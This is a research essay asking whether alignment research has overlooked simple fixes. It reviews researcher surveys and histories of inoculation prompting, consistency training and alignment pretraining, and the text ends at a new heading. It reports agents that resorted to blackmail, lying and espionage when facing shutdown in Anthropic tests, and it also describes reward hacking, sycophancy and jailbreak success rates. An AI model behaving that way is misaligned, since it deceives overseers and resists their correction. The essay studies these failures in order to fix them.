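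The findings about age are harder to apply to alignment, because it changes so much faster than biomedicine. The trend in citations makes a scientist's references about ten months older over a ten-year career. That matters little in a field whose important papers stay useful for decades, but ten months can cover more than one generation of language models. A remedy that an experienced researcher remembers failing may have failed because the model was too weak to follow the instructions. A newcomer who has never heard of the failure might try the remedy and find that it now works.

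## What safety researchers say is missing

Older sciences offer only hints about what alignment researchers might be overlooking. The researchers themselves should have a better idea, and several groups have surveyed them.

### What alignment researchers said in 2024

AE Studio, a technology consultancy that has moved into alignment research, ran one of these surveys. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 people, nearly all of whom found the survey through a LessWrong post. Most were under 30, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

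Respondents generally did not think that current research covered the plausible approaches well or was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. More than 55% agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, although they expected their colleagues to be less keen.

Yet they saw the most promise in interpretability and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), both of which were already popular. Methods for changing a model's behaviour ranked next, followed by plans to have AI do the alignment work, and theory ranked last.

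These answers are compatible. As in Kitcher's model, researchers can all sensibly pick the most promising method and still be right when they say the field covers too few approaches.

AE Studio had an interest in the results. It describes itself as keen on neglected approaches, and Berg and colleagues present the survey as a reason to pursue them. The company also promotes its research on its website by saying that fewer than one in ten of the "top alignment researchers" it surveyed expected today's methods to solve the core problem before AGI. But someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard would give that answer even if the field had covered every plausible approach. To its credit, the company released the anonymised data, so anyone who distrusts its interpretation can check it.

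The answer about coverage is more relevant, but it concerns approaches to alignment as a whole. A respondent could believe that the field has neglected entire theories of how to align a superintelligence and still believe it has tried every simple fix for flattery.

The sample may also represent the field poorly. One commenter, who had given up on the survey partway through, suspected that busy people had done the same. He expected the remaining respondents to be more junior and less involved, and the leaders among them to run small, informal organisations. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for over a year, and some worked at places such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This shows that most respondents worked on alignment, but a single respondent would be enough to put an organisation on that list.

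The commenter was probably right that the sample leaned towards newcomers. About 60% of respondents had been involved for less than two years, while head counts of technical staff suggest that roughly a third to a half, or somewhat more, had been in the field for less than *three* years. The head counts leave out students and independent researchers, which may explain some of the difference.

In written answers, several respondents asked for more cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. Others mentioned neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy. Few explained how to bring these disciplines in. Women were more likely than men to want a more multidisciplinary field, which suggests that a field's makeup affects which disciplines its members think it needs. But men outnumbered women by about nine to one, so the comparison depends on roughly a dozen women.

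### Other samples with similar preferences

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of important papers in each of 105 technical areas, rather than relying on LessWrong. Of those invited, 53 took part. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the areas they knew for importance and for tractability, which meant how far $10 million over two years would advance the work. Each area's score was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

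Evaluations again ranked high and theory ranked low. But the theory at the bottom was mostly mathematics about how neural networks learn, whereas AE Studio's theory category included designs for provably safe systems, so the two surveys agree less than their rankings suggest. *What should AI safety be trying to achieve* drew on 17 interviews and found the most enthusiasm for interpretability, evaluations and governance research, but warns that the interviewees are not a representative sample.

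The scores O'Brien and colleagues report depend on very few people. The top area, forecasting what larger models will be able to do, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. Because respondents rated areas they knew, some may also have been promoting their own work.

All the areas about interactions between several AI systems ranked in the top 30, but few of the safety papers in the conference count covered this subject. Researchers therefore seem to value it more than they publish on it. However, only about seven people rated each of the leading areas in this group, and "multi-agent security" is a broad subject that might yield a fix, not a specific fix that has been overlooked.

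Of the 43 respondents who described their backgrounds, 84% came from machine learning or computer science. Even so, several of those who commented on evaluation methods wanted to borrow from experimental psychology. They suggested checking that a test measures what it is supposed to, and controlling for other factors that could explain the result. These changes would improve the tests rather than the models, but better tests would make it easier to tell whether a simple fix works.

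The researchers who ran the survey deliberately left social and governance questions off their list of areas. A psychologist's idea might therefore not have fit any area on the list, and respondents could not rate a gap that was not listed.

Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) argue in *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* that the main thing missing is alignment work itself. They point out that much of the AI safety community works on evaluations, risk assessment, policy and other subjects that help with alignment only indirectly. They don't say this is a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. Their title is true only if "alignment" is defined narrowly, since alignment training was one of the largest topics in the conference count. They put work on making current models behave well in a separate category, which might also help with more ambitious alignment. Most simple fixes would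 belong in that category.

If many more researchers measure faults than try to remove them, simple fixes could go untested whatever disciplines the researchers come from. A psychologist who joined such a field might spend her time designing better tests for flattery and never test a remedy.

### Studying people

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked why researchers who want to protect people from AI so seldom collect data from people. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited mostly from attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings together people from both areas.

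The survey included 32 technical researchers and 26 sociotechnical ones, who worked in areas such as psychology, social science and human-computer interaction. Another 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophy or ethics. Only seven people worked in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about the engineers who decide which fixes go into products.

Respondents had an average of 4.4 years' experience. Bo and colleagues describe this as experience in AI safety and ethics, but their printed survey question covers research on AI or related topics. Someone who moved into safety last year after nine years in machine learning could have answered "10". Respondents' average time in safety and ethics is therefore probably shorter than 4.4 years.

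In every discipline, respondents to Bo and colleagues' survey rated their willingness to include research with human subjects higher than how often they did it. This gap may not show neglect, because the willingness scale ran from "definitely not" to "definitely" and the frequency scale from "never" to "always". Most people would probably show a similar gap if asked about exercise. The survey also did not ask about practice and aspiration for other methods. Researchers might equally wish that they did more mathematics or ran larger experiments, in which case the gap would mainly show that they are short of time.

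The comparison between disciplines is more informative. Bo and colleagues described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be against each. For biased decisions by AI, for example, one option was to test the system on standard sets of data about bias, and another was to study what had happened to the people it had judged. A statistical model then estimated how much more useful people rated the human methods than the others. Adding up its coefficients gives these differences, in points on a five-point scale:

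| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (high risk, current) | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction (high risk, future) | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Programmers losing their skills (low risk, current) | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Loss of languages (low risk, future) | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Relative to the alternatives, technical researchers rated human methods 0.32 points lower than sociotechnical researchers did. On these estimates, technical researchers still preferred human methods to address biased decisions, were close to neutral on two other risks, and preferred the alternatives only for the loss of languages.

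Bo and colleagues say that technical researchers "undervalue" human methods, but the difference between technical and sociotechnical researchers does not show which group is right. Sociotechnical researchers might overvalue the methods they were trained in. Everyone on Bo's team has also done research with human subjects, so the team is not neutral either. The team suspects that people who dislike such research were less likely to take part and that the real difference is larger. That seems likely, but the survey can't confirm it.

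Technical researchers also reported the least collaboration across disciplines. This fits the co-authorship records, in which safety researchers mostly write papers with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers with other ethics researchers.

### Time, money and supervisors

Respondents then rated how much different obstacles had kept them from doing research with human participants, on a scale reported as 0 to 4. Lack of time scored highest, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. Career worries scored only 0.9.

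Doubts about whether human studies are robust or useful held back technical and sociotechnical researchers equally, scoring 1.1 in both groups. But uncertainty about how to carry out such studies scored 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.9 among sociotechnical ones. This suggests that the technical researchers mostly lacked practical knowledge, which a collaborator could supply fairly easily, and were not especially skeptical of such studies.

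In the interviews, one researcher said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another planned a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, at a cost of about $300,000, but gave it up after losing a major grant. These are only two estimates, for very different projects, and a short online experiment would cost far less than the neuroscience study. Still, someone who can finish a benchmark paper in a few months has an obvious reason not to spend those months recruiting participants and waiting for ethics approval.

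Supervisors and colleagues can also discourage research with people. One student's mentors opposed working with human subjects. Another, who described their advisor as caring only about benchmarks and AGI, was quietly fitting the work they valued into what looked like an ordinary AI doctorate. A third feared that colleagues in a theoretical group would dismiss human studies as "woman" research. Prestige can therefore be a serious obstacle for some people, even though career worries scored low on average. The alignment fellowships give mentors similar influence over what junior researchers study, and Bo and colleagues recommend that these programmes add tracks for research with people.

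Some of the interviewees' doubts are reasonable. Several criticised existing studies for poor controls or for measures that did not answer the research question. A company may also replace a model before a long study of it ends. Some technical researchers pointed out that benchmarks also have problems. One complained that people invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as a measure of goodness.

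Bo and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without human studies. Researchers who built methods for explaining AI decisions assumed that explanations would help people work with AI. When others tested this on people, they found that explanations can lead users to rely too much on the system and make worse decisions. A technical test would have missed this because the problem was in how people reacted.

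A simple fix for flattery could fail in the same way. Even if the sealed answer worked perfectly on a benchmark, users might find the chatbot stubborn and switch to another one, or trust it too much because it no longer seemed to flatter them. Finding out would require testing it with people.

But researchers could think of the sealed answer, and run the first tests on models, without recruiting participants. Bo and colleagues measured the use of psychology's methods rather than its ideas. Most of the obstacles they found, such as ethics approval and finding participants, do not explain why researchers would overlook an idea they could test on a chatbot.

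### Calls for a wider range of people

Some alignment researchers argue on forums that their field needs more academic diversity. According to one post on the Effective Altruism Forum, researchers were asking for it, but PIBBSS and Refine, two programmes designed to attract people from many backgrounds, had struggled to find them. The post's author partly blamed the advice that students receive. If a careers guide lists only existing technical agendas, a student without much mathematics may conclude that she has nothing to contribute to alignment. The author wasn't sure whether wanting more diversity was a fringe view, but the AE Studio survey suggests that it wasn't, at least among people who read LessWrong.

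Another post criticizes the reading that newcomers must do before anyone takes them seriously, most of it by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If everyone learns about AI risk from the same few texts, they are more likely to make the same mistakes. As an example, the post cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued that classic warnings about AI had blurred the difference between a sudden leap *to* AGI and a sudden leap *from* AGI to superintelligence. This is decent evidence that a shared assumption can escape notice. But it concerns a forecast, and people may overlook a flaw in a forecast more easily than a remedy they could simply test.

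One researcher replied that he had started working on AI safety before reading Bostrom and had disliked the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. He brought methods from numerical computing, which made him think about systems that always contain small errors. He also said he had learned a great deal from others in the field. Another commenter said many leading researchers accept only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky say.

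The conference count supports them, because most of the conference's recent safety papers have no visible link to the main safety organisations. But they were defending the field against the charge that everyone in it has the same intellectual influences. A field could have a hundred independent thinkers from mathematical subjects such as numerical computing and still have no one who knows much about conformity or auctions.

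### Is the neglect of psychology justified?

Another commenter agreed that alignment researchers neglect psychology, but said they probably should. The commenter argued that people find it easy to have opinions about psychology, and that many of those opinions are badly wrong. In the commenter's view, training in mathematics teaches the precision that AI safety needs, while training in psychology usually does not. Encouraging psychological approaches might also persuade people without that precision that the problem is easier than it is. The commenter still thought insights from psychology or philosophy might one day make alignment easier.

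A cognitive science student objected that mathematics, AI and computer science made up more than 60% of the courses in their degree. This is only one student's degree, but it shows that people don't always have to choose between psychology and mathematics. A psychologist with a good idea can also work with somebody who knows the mathematics.

The argument for neglecting other disciplines is strongest where researchers can rely only on careful reasoning, as in a proof about a system that nobody has built. It is weak for simple fixes, because a remedy for flattery can be tested in the same way even if a vague thinker proposed it. Experimental psychologists are also trained in kinds of precision that many machine learning researchers are not, such as ruling out other explanations for a result. Some of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents wanted to borrow this precision.

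### Do newcomers converge on the same ideas?

In the post about newcomers' shared ideas, johnswentworth guessed that about 75% of those from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. If everyone else had a different idea, the measure of concentration used for the conference papers would give

effective number of ideas = 1 / 0.75² ≈ 1.8.

A hundred newcomers would then add roughly as much variety as two people with different ideas. But he counted several proposals as one idea, including training an AI to interpret another's internals and training it to criticise another's plans. Splitting the 75% into three equally common ideas raises the effective number of ideas to 5.3. Using AI to help with alignment also looks more promising than it did in 2022, now that Anthropic reports that AI agents have devised training methods that improve results on safety benchmarks.

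The 75% figure is a guess by someone who was training about a dozen people at MATS that summer. He also guessed that newcomers take about five years to reach plausibly useful work, and that his part of the programme had saved the typical participant about three of those years. MATS could test the claim about first ideas fairly easily by asking each of its roughly 2,000 applicants to describe one idea, then having judges group the answers without seeing who wrote them. If applicants from economics and control theory gave the same answers as everyone else, recruiting them for their different ideas would make much less sense.

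Training may also make people more alike after they enter the field. In one exercise, johnswentworth had participants spend two days learning to predict his objections and a third learning to predict Yudkowsky's. Jan_Kulveit commented that too many people imagining Yudkowsky's objections had probably harmed alignment research by pushing them to think in a crude version of his terms. johnswentworth replied that he had designed the exercise to keep the imagined person's views separate from the participant's own, and that participants who disagreed with him sometimes said their imagined John had made the same objection he did. This is some evidence that people can learn a mentor's objections without accepting them, but it doesn't show whether they go on to test ideas the mentor would reject.

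johnswentworth thought that experience elsewhere helps. He had seen philosophers progress unusually fast, and he expected the same of people who had founded startups. His own five years on neighbouring problems had saved him perhaps three or four years in alignment, which would not have been worthwhile for that reason alone. For someone who already has those years behind them, however, the saving is free.

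Another commenter, a senior researcher from an outside discipline, argued that insiders are the ones whose ideas are too similar, because they share tools, concepts and tastes as well as theories. The commenter proposed inviting experienced outsiders to small workshops to see which of them work well with the experts. The commenter admitted that this might be self-serving, but a poorly chosen guest would waste only one place for a few days.

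A psychology professor made a case for experienced outsiders. He suggested that established researchers may also begin with bad ideas about alignment, but that psychologists, economists and philosophers would each begin with different ones. This may be the best reply to the worry about convergence.

### From a gap to a working fix

Suppose that nearly every alignment researcher agreed that the field needed more psychologists. That would still say little about whether psychologists have a fix that works. Bayes' rule shows why:

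odds that a missed fix exists, given the opinion = odds before × (chance of the opinion if one exists / chance of the opinion if none exists).

People call for more disciplines for many reasons, including politeness, curiosity and general worry about the future, so they would probably do so whether or not the field had missed a simple fix. In an invented example, a majority would want a more multidisciplinary field 90% of the time if psychology held a missed fix and 80% of the time if it did not. Someone who thought such a fix was 20% likely should then raise that only to about 22% on learning that a majority wants more disciplines.

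Asking more people would not help much, because they may share reasons or have read the same posts. Researchers who know little psychology can't tell what it contains, and those who know it well often have a stake in the answer, as AE Studio does with neglected approaches.

A more useful survey would ask respondents to name a fix they have never seen tested and could test in two weeks. Someone could then search for earlier attempts and test a random sample of the fixes for which they found none.

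## Who found some simple training fixes, and how late

A survey can collect only guesses about untried fixes, but dated records of fixes that were eventually tried show who ran the first test and how long the failure had been known by then. Three recent examples come from inside machine learning. Each changes how developers train a model and takes only a few sentences to describe.

### Asking for the behaviour nobody wants

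Developers often train a model on example answers, or reward it for passing an automatic check. If the examples or the check are flawed, the model can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that gives the right output only for the one test it is given. Developers usually fix this by improving the examples or the check, which can be expensive.

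Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, left the flawed answers alone and changed the questions. Suppose that a training problem asks for a function that reverses a word, and shows one test in which "cat" should become "tac". The flawed answer is a function that always returns "tac". Training on many such pairs teaches the model to cheat. To inoculate the model, a developer does the following:

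1. Add a sentence to each problem that asks for the cheating, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case".
2. Train the model on the same flawed answers as before.
3. Leave the sentence out when people use the model.

The model learns to cheat when someone asks for it, and cheats less when nobody does.

Wichers and colleagues think the added sentence removes the pressure to pick up a general habit. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that the model either cheats or solves the problem properly, and that it currently cheats with probability *p*. Then

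push towards cheating from one training example ∝ 1 − *p*.

In an invented example, if the model cheats 1% of the time on the plain problem, the push is 0.99. If the added sentence raises the rate to 90%, the push falls to 0.1 because the model has little left to learn.

The evidence mostly fits this explanation. Sentences that drew out more bad behaviour before training tended to protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. But the sentences also protected one model, Qwen 2, even though none of them made it cheat before training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work that attributes part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt. That can't explain the whole benefit either, since unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" did much worse in the original experiments.

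With two of the four sentences tried, Qwen 2 did better at the coding problems than before training, even though every answer it trained on was a cheat. It probably still learned from those answers how to follow instructions and write valid code. Inoculation also reduced sycophancy in a small model trained on conversations in which the user was always right.

A second group published the same idea that month. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, mainly studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour with each of three training datasets. One of these datasets contained only unpopular tastes in art, such as a liking for out-of-tune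 recorder solos.

The exact wording matters a lot. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Most instructions to praise the user did not reduce sycophancy at all. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that some inoculation prompts failed to draw out the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the model refused, and its researchers had to choose the best of ten rewordings. Someone who had thought of inoculation earlier and briefly tested an instruction to praise the user might well have concluded that the idea didn't work.

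### Fellows, mentors and a clue

The remedy came about five years after reward hacking was well known, since Wichers and colleagues cite a collection of examples from 2020. Researchers had documented sycophancy in language models by 2022, about three years before the remedy. Emergent misalignment was much newer, since Betley and colleagues described it only in February 2025.

They also found that models that learned to write insecure code did not become broadly misaligned, on the tests used at the time, if the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Tan and colleagues explain this result as a kind of inoculation.

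The two groups found out about each other while both were testing the idea, and Tan suggested the name that both adopted. A third paper that month, by Azarbal and colleagues, applied a similar method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Three of its authors, including Wichers, also worked on the first paper, so it was not an independent discovery. Still, when two groups reach the same idea within months, something has probably just made it easier to think of, and that could plausibly be the result about educational requests.

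Fellowship programmes had a large part in this. Wichers and colleagues report that two of their paper's eleven authors were Anthropic Fellows and five were in MATS. Wichers, one of the Anthropic Fellows, ran the main experiments, and three of the MATS participants built the first working version. The other four authors, from Anthropic, Redwood Research and Constellation, advised.

People on placements for newcomers therefore did most of the work, but fellows often work on a mentor's idea, and the list of contributions doesn't show who first proposed the technique or how far into their careers the contributors were. Tan and colleagues did their research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and their paper also lists affiliations but not career histories.

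### A fast adoption and a partial cure

AI companies can take up a fix like this quickly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic paper as evidence that the company had already used inoculation to train its production models. Less than three months of 2025 remained after the October papers, so Anthropic either moved very fast or was using the method before outsiders could read about it. Two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, were also trained with inoculation, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

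Inoculation gives only partial protection. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembled the one from training. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the bad behaviour if its form was similar. The problem shrank but did not disappear when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to what Anthropic probably does.

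*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. In two Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that most strongly brought back a suppressed behaviour were those that put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Inoculation seems to leave the bad behaviour in place but tie it to a trigger. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that it protects only partially against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

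This bears on whether the field missed a simple fix, because a two-week test using only ordinary questions would have made the fix for emergent misalignment look almost complete. Tan and colleagues found in their first paper that some misalignment remained, but only because they also tested other instructions. Even "You write secure code" could bring back the wider misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code.

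### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training is a close relative of the sealed answer, the invented remedy in which a chatbot stores its answer first. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe a version that works on the model's answers:

1. Ask the model a plain question, such as "What is 2+2?" with two options, and save its answer.
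2. Add something irrelevant to the question, such as a user's remark that they like the wrong option.
3. Train the model to give the saved answer to the altered question.

The sealed answer needs an extra call to the model for every message, whereas consistency training is done once. But the sealed answer lets a user change the model's response with a fact or an argument. The sycophancy training contained only bare preferences for wrong options, so it gives no reason to expect that the model will still change its response when given a good argument.

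Irpan and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, also used the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a role-play. On one set of harmful requests, jailbreaks worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.8% of the time before the training and 2.9% after.

The trained model also more often refused harmless requests that looked harmful. It answered about 76% of them in a test of fewer than 200 prompts chosen to be confusing. The researchers expect that adding ordinary examples of such requests would reduce the problem, but they did not test this.

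They had invented a second version, which trains the model's internal activity on the altered question to match its activity on the plain one. They expected this either to be too hard to train or to work much better than matching answers. Instead, it reduced sycophancy about equally well and was less effective against jailbreaks, though it caused fewer unnecessary refusals. Experienced people at a leading laboratory had guessed wrong about their own method, which is a good reason to run a quick test even when an expert thinks the result is obvious.

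Chua and colleagues had already published the version that matches answers in March 2024, as a way to reduce biases such as sycophancy. That was about fifteen months after a 2022 study had documented sycophancy in language models. Researchers were already using the general idea by 2020, training models to give the same prediction for an original example and an altered copy, such as a rotated image. In this case the technique existed in the same discipline before the failure was well known, but somebody still had to apply it to that failure.

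### When consistency makes things worse

A model that behaves badly on plain questions can learn to behave badly more consistently. Irpan and colleagues saw this risk, and trained only on cases in which the model's original behaviour was safe. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, examined what happens without that precaution. They deliberately trained open models to have particular faults, applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the faults again. The table gives the average change for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues used, in percentage points:

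| Fault | Matching answers | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The 10.0-point rise could be chance, but most of the other five methods also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is easier to disrupt because it varies a lot, whereas sycophancy is a stable habit that takes much the same form each time.

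They attribute the conflict with the earlier result to their models already being sycophantic, so the saved answers were often sycophantic too. The plain questions in their example include no opinion to agree with, but a model trained to flatter might still open with praise. Copying that praise into a reply to a wrong answer would confirm the mistake.

This is less alarming for finished chatbots. Across the five methods in which a model generates or selects its own training answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models without post-training but hardly changed in post-trained versions. Africa and Mani therefore recommend dealing with sycophancy first. They also found that 489 of 494 runs complied more with harmful requests after consistency training, as scored by one measure, although the average score was still low. The method is easy to describe, but its effect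 depends on the fault, the model and the stage of training.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

In pretraining, their initial training, language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. If a model learns from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, adding stories about AI systems that behave well might improve its behavior.

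Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered it a good and a bad action. Then, for each of 2,671 of these questions, other models wrote thousands of news stories, lectures, film plots and other documents in which an AI faced a similar choice. The AI chose well in one set of documents and badly in another. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary text, with documents from one set or the other making up about 1% of the training data.

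| Text used in pretraining | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column makes it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the right choices. The benefit also remained after post-training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good stories made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained with ordinary text. Training with good stories lowered average scores on tests of ability by 2 to 4 points.

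After post-training, even the model pretrained with extra stories about bad AI did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. The study ran each kind of pretraining only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. It also tested a small model by having it choose between two described actions, which is very different from observing how an AI acts. The method did not prevent emergent misalignment.

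Tice and colleagues credit essays by four earlier writers for much of their interest in the subject. The oldest is from 2022. One from 2025, by Alexander Turner, concerns "self-fulfilling misalignment", the worry that talk of bad AI helps to produce it. People had therefore discussed the problem in public before what Tice and colleagues describe as the first controlled study of it. This is the clearest of the three cases in which researchers had much of the idea but no test of it.

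The team came from Geodesic Research (a project of Meridian, a Cambridge organisation), two universities and the UK AI Security Institute. Its paper does not mention a fellowship or give anyone's level of experience.

Another suggestion was tested sooner. Tice and colleagues asked whether something like inoculation could work during pretraining. Later in 2026, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reported trying it in the last part of pretraining. In an experiment that trained models on two tasks at once, ordinary inoculation prompting worked better than this method on questions with no added instructions.

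### How much of the delay was avoidable

The time between a failure and its remedy overstates how long people overlooked the remedy, because the tools may not have existed. A fairer measure is

avoidable delay = date of first test − date when the failure was known *and* the tools were ready.

Someone could have run a version of the inoculation coding experiment about 21 months before the October papers. The method slightly improved the coding of Mixtral Instruct, a model its developers had described in January 2024, and the experiment used problems adapted from a set published in 2021. Researchers had also been training models on text with special labels since 2019, and with tags for good and bad text since 2023. Weaker models may explain why nobody found inoculation in 2021, but not why nobody found it in 2024.

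Researchers may have found this fix late because they had little reason to look for it. The experiment would have corrected models deliberately taught to cheat, and it may not have seemed worth doing until cheating in real training became a bigger worry. Developers may also see a failure without knowing where it comes from. While training its Claude 4 models, Anthropic found that they sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests. The company knew that its safety training had to improve, but did not at first know the cause.

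Cost is a better excuse for the delay in testing alignment pretraining. Each full run used about 20,000 hours of computing time on H100s, which are powerful AI chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $40,000, more than three times a MATS fellow's computing budget. Tice and colleagues say they could not have done the work without free software and data from other groups.

However, they also tried adding the good stories only at the end, in an extra billion tokens of training. After post-training, this model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, not much worse than the 13.2% for stories throughout. If cost is proportional to the amount of text, the extra training took about 36 hours, or roughly $70. Writing the documents and repeating the post-training would cost more, but a fellow with an open model could probably have afforded a rough version. They needed the expensive runs to show that starting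 earlier adds so little.

None of the three fixes needed knowledge from outside machine learning, which is evidence that a lack of psychologists or economists doesn't explain every late fix. Even when a field has many people with the right training, a simple experiment can go undone for a year or more.

The cases also do not show that newcomers are better at finding such fixes. Fellowships now produce so many graduates that some would co-write successful papers even without a special talent for simple ideas. The consistency work at Google DeepMind had no visible connection to a fellowship.

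The three cases also involve some of the same people, so they are not independent samples of the field. David Africa co-wrote the inoculation paper by Tan's group, the study of alignment pretraining and the critique of consistency training. Turner co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper, the reinforcement learning version of inoculation and the essay that influenced Tice's team. The overlap may mean that a few people are unusually willing to try simple things, or that few people work on this kind of training at all.

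### The fixes still missing from the record

A list of known fixes makes the typical delay in finding a fix look shorter than it is, because it leaves out fixes that nobody has found yet.

Suppose that 100 simple fixes became testable five years ago, and that each has a 10% chance of being found in any year. Researchers would have found about 41 by now, after an average wait of 2.8 years. The average wait for all 100 would be ten years, because 59 would still be missing. If researchers had instead found 20 fixes in each of the five years, the average wait would be 3 years and none would be missing. We cannot tell from three case histories whether a field is like the first example, which has missed most of its simple fixes, or the second, which has found them all.

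The record also leaves out most of the simple fixes that people tried and dropped, so we can't tell from it how often such fixes work. Three successes in six attempts would suggest that almost any neglected idea is worth two weeks of work, but if there were six hundred attempts, that would suggest researchers are right to be choosy.

A survey could avoid both problems by collecting a list of untested fixes. Five years later, someone could check which ones people had tried and which had worked.

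## Which fixes came from psychology, economics and control theory

Inoculation prompting, consistency training and stories about well-behaved AI all came from machine learning. If there are many simple fixes in other disciplines that alignment researchers have missed, at least some of the methods already borrowed from those disciplines should work well and should have been hard for machine learning researchers to find on their own.

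### Social scientists as testers

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI made an early call for psychologists in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019). They pointed out that developers planned to ask people what they want and train models on the answers. But people's answers depend on how the question is asked. For example, they may judge an action differently if the question contains the word "morally", and they choose inconsistently between gambles when the choice is complicated.

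One alignment proposal, called debate, has two AI systems argue while a human judge decides who is right. Irving and Askell wanted to study it without AI, by having people play the debaters. They feared that the models of 2019 were too weak to reveal problems that appear only when debaters discuss difficult questions about values. Such experiments call for someone who knows how people reason and how to design a careful study, and Irving and Askell did not think a background in machine learning was enough. OpenAI said it would hire social scientists, and several of its researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford.

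Research on debate continued with *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024). As the second title suggests, language models could by then play the debaters, which removed one of the reasons for using people.

This is weak evidence that psychology holds missed fixes, because AI researchers came up with debate and wanted social scientists to test whether it worked with real people. Skill at testing is still valuable and probably still scarce, since technical researchers rate studies of people as less useful than their sociotechnical colleagues do.

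The essay comes close to a simple fix. If the wording of a question changes people's ratings, a developer could change the rating form, for example by asking raters to mark whether an answer is true before they say how much they like it. This could reduce the reward for flattery. A questionnaire designer would probably think of this sooner than a programmer would. Irving and Askell did not propose this change, however, and a developer would have to test it.

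### Treating a model like a disloyal employee

Organisations have long tried to stop employees from stealing, leaking secrets or sabotaging their work, a problem known as insider risk. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* compared AI agents to such employees. According to Radical Compliance's *Oh Boy* (2025), a blog post for audit and compliance staff, Anthropic tested agents that faced being shut down or received instructions that conflicted with their original aims. The agents resorted to tactics including blackmail, lying and espionage. The scenarios were artificial, and at the time Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

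Measures that work on disloyal employees might also work on a model that behaves like one. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a model with access to sensitive material and the freedom to act poses much the same risk as a person in that position, but that insider-risk policies do not yet cover models. It recommends that governments adapt established measures such as continuous evaluation and monitoring.

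Employers also try to prevent harm by giving staff a safe way to object. Gomez tested such measures on language models in a simulated setting in 2025. Harmful actions became much rarer when the models had a trusted channel for raising concerns.

A channel like this is a simple fix, since a developer needs little more than an address and a few sentences telling the agent when to use it. The idea comes from outside machine learning, but it wasn't overlooked for long, because the test came in the same year as Anthropic's report.

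The simulation leaves two doubts. A model in an invented story may use the channel because it takes the mention of one as a hint about how the story should end. A real channel also needs someone to answer it, and it might stop working if agents sent thousands of messages a day and nobody acted on them. A short simulation would not reveal this.

### Contracts that leave things out

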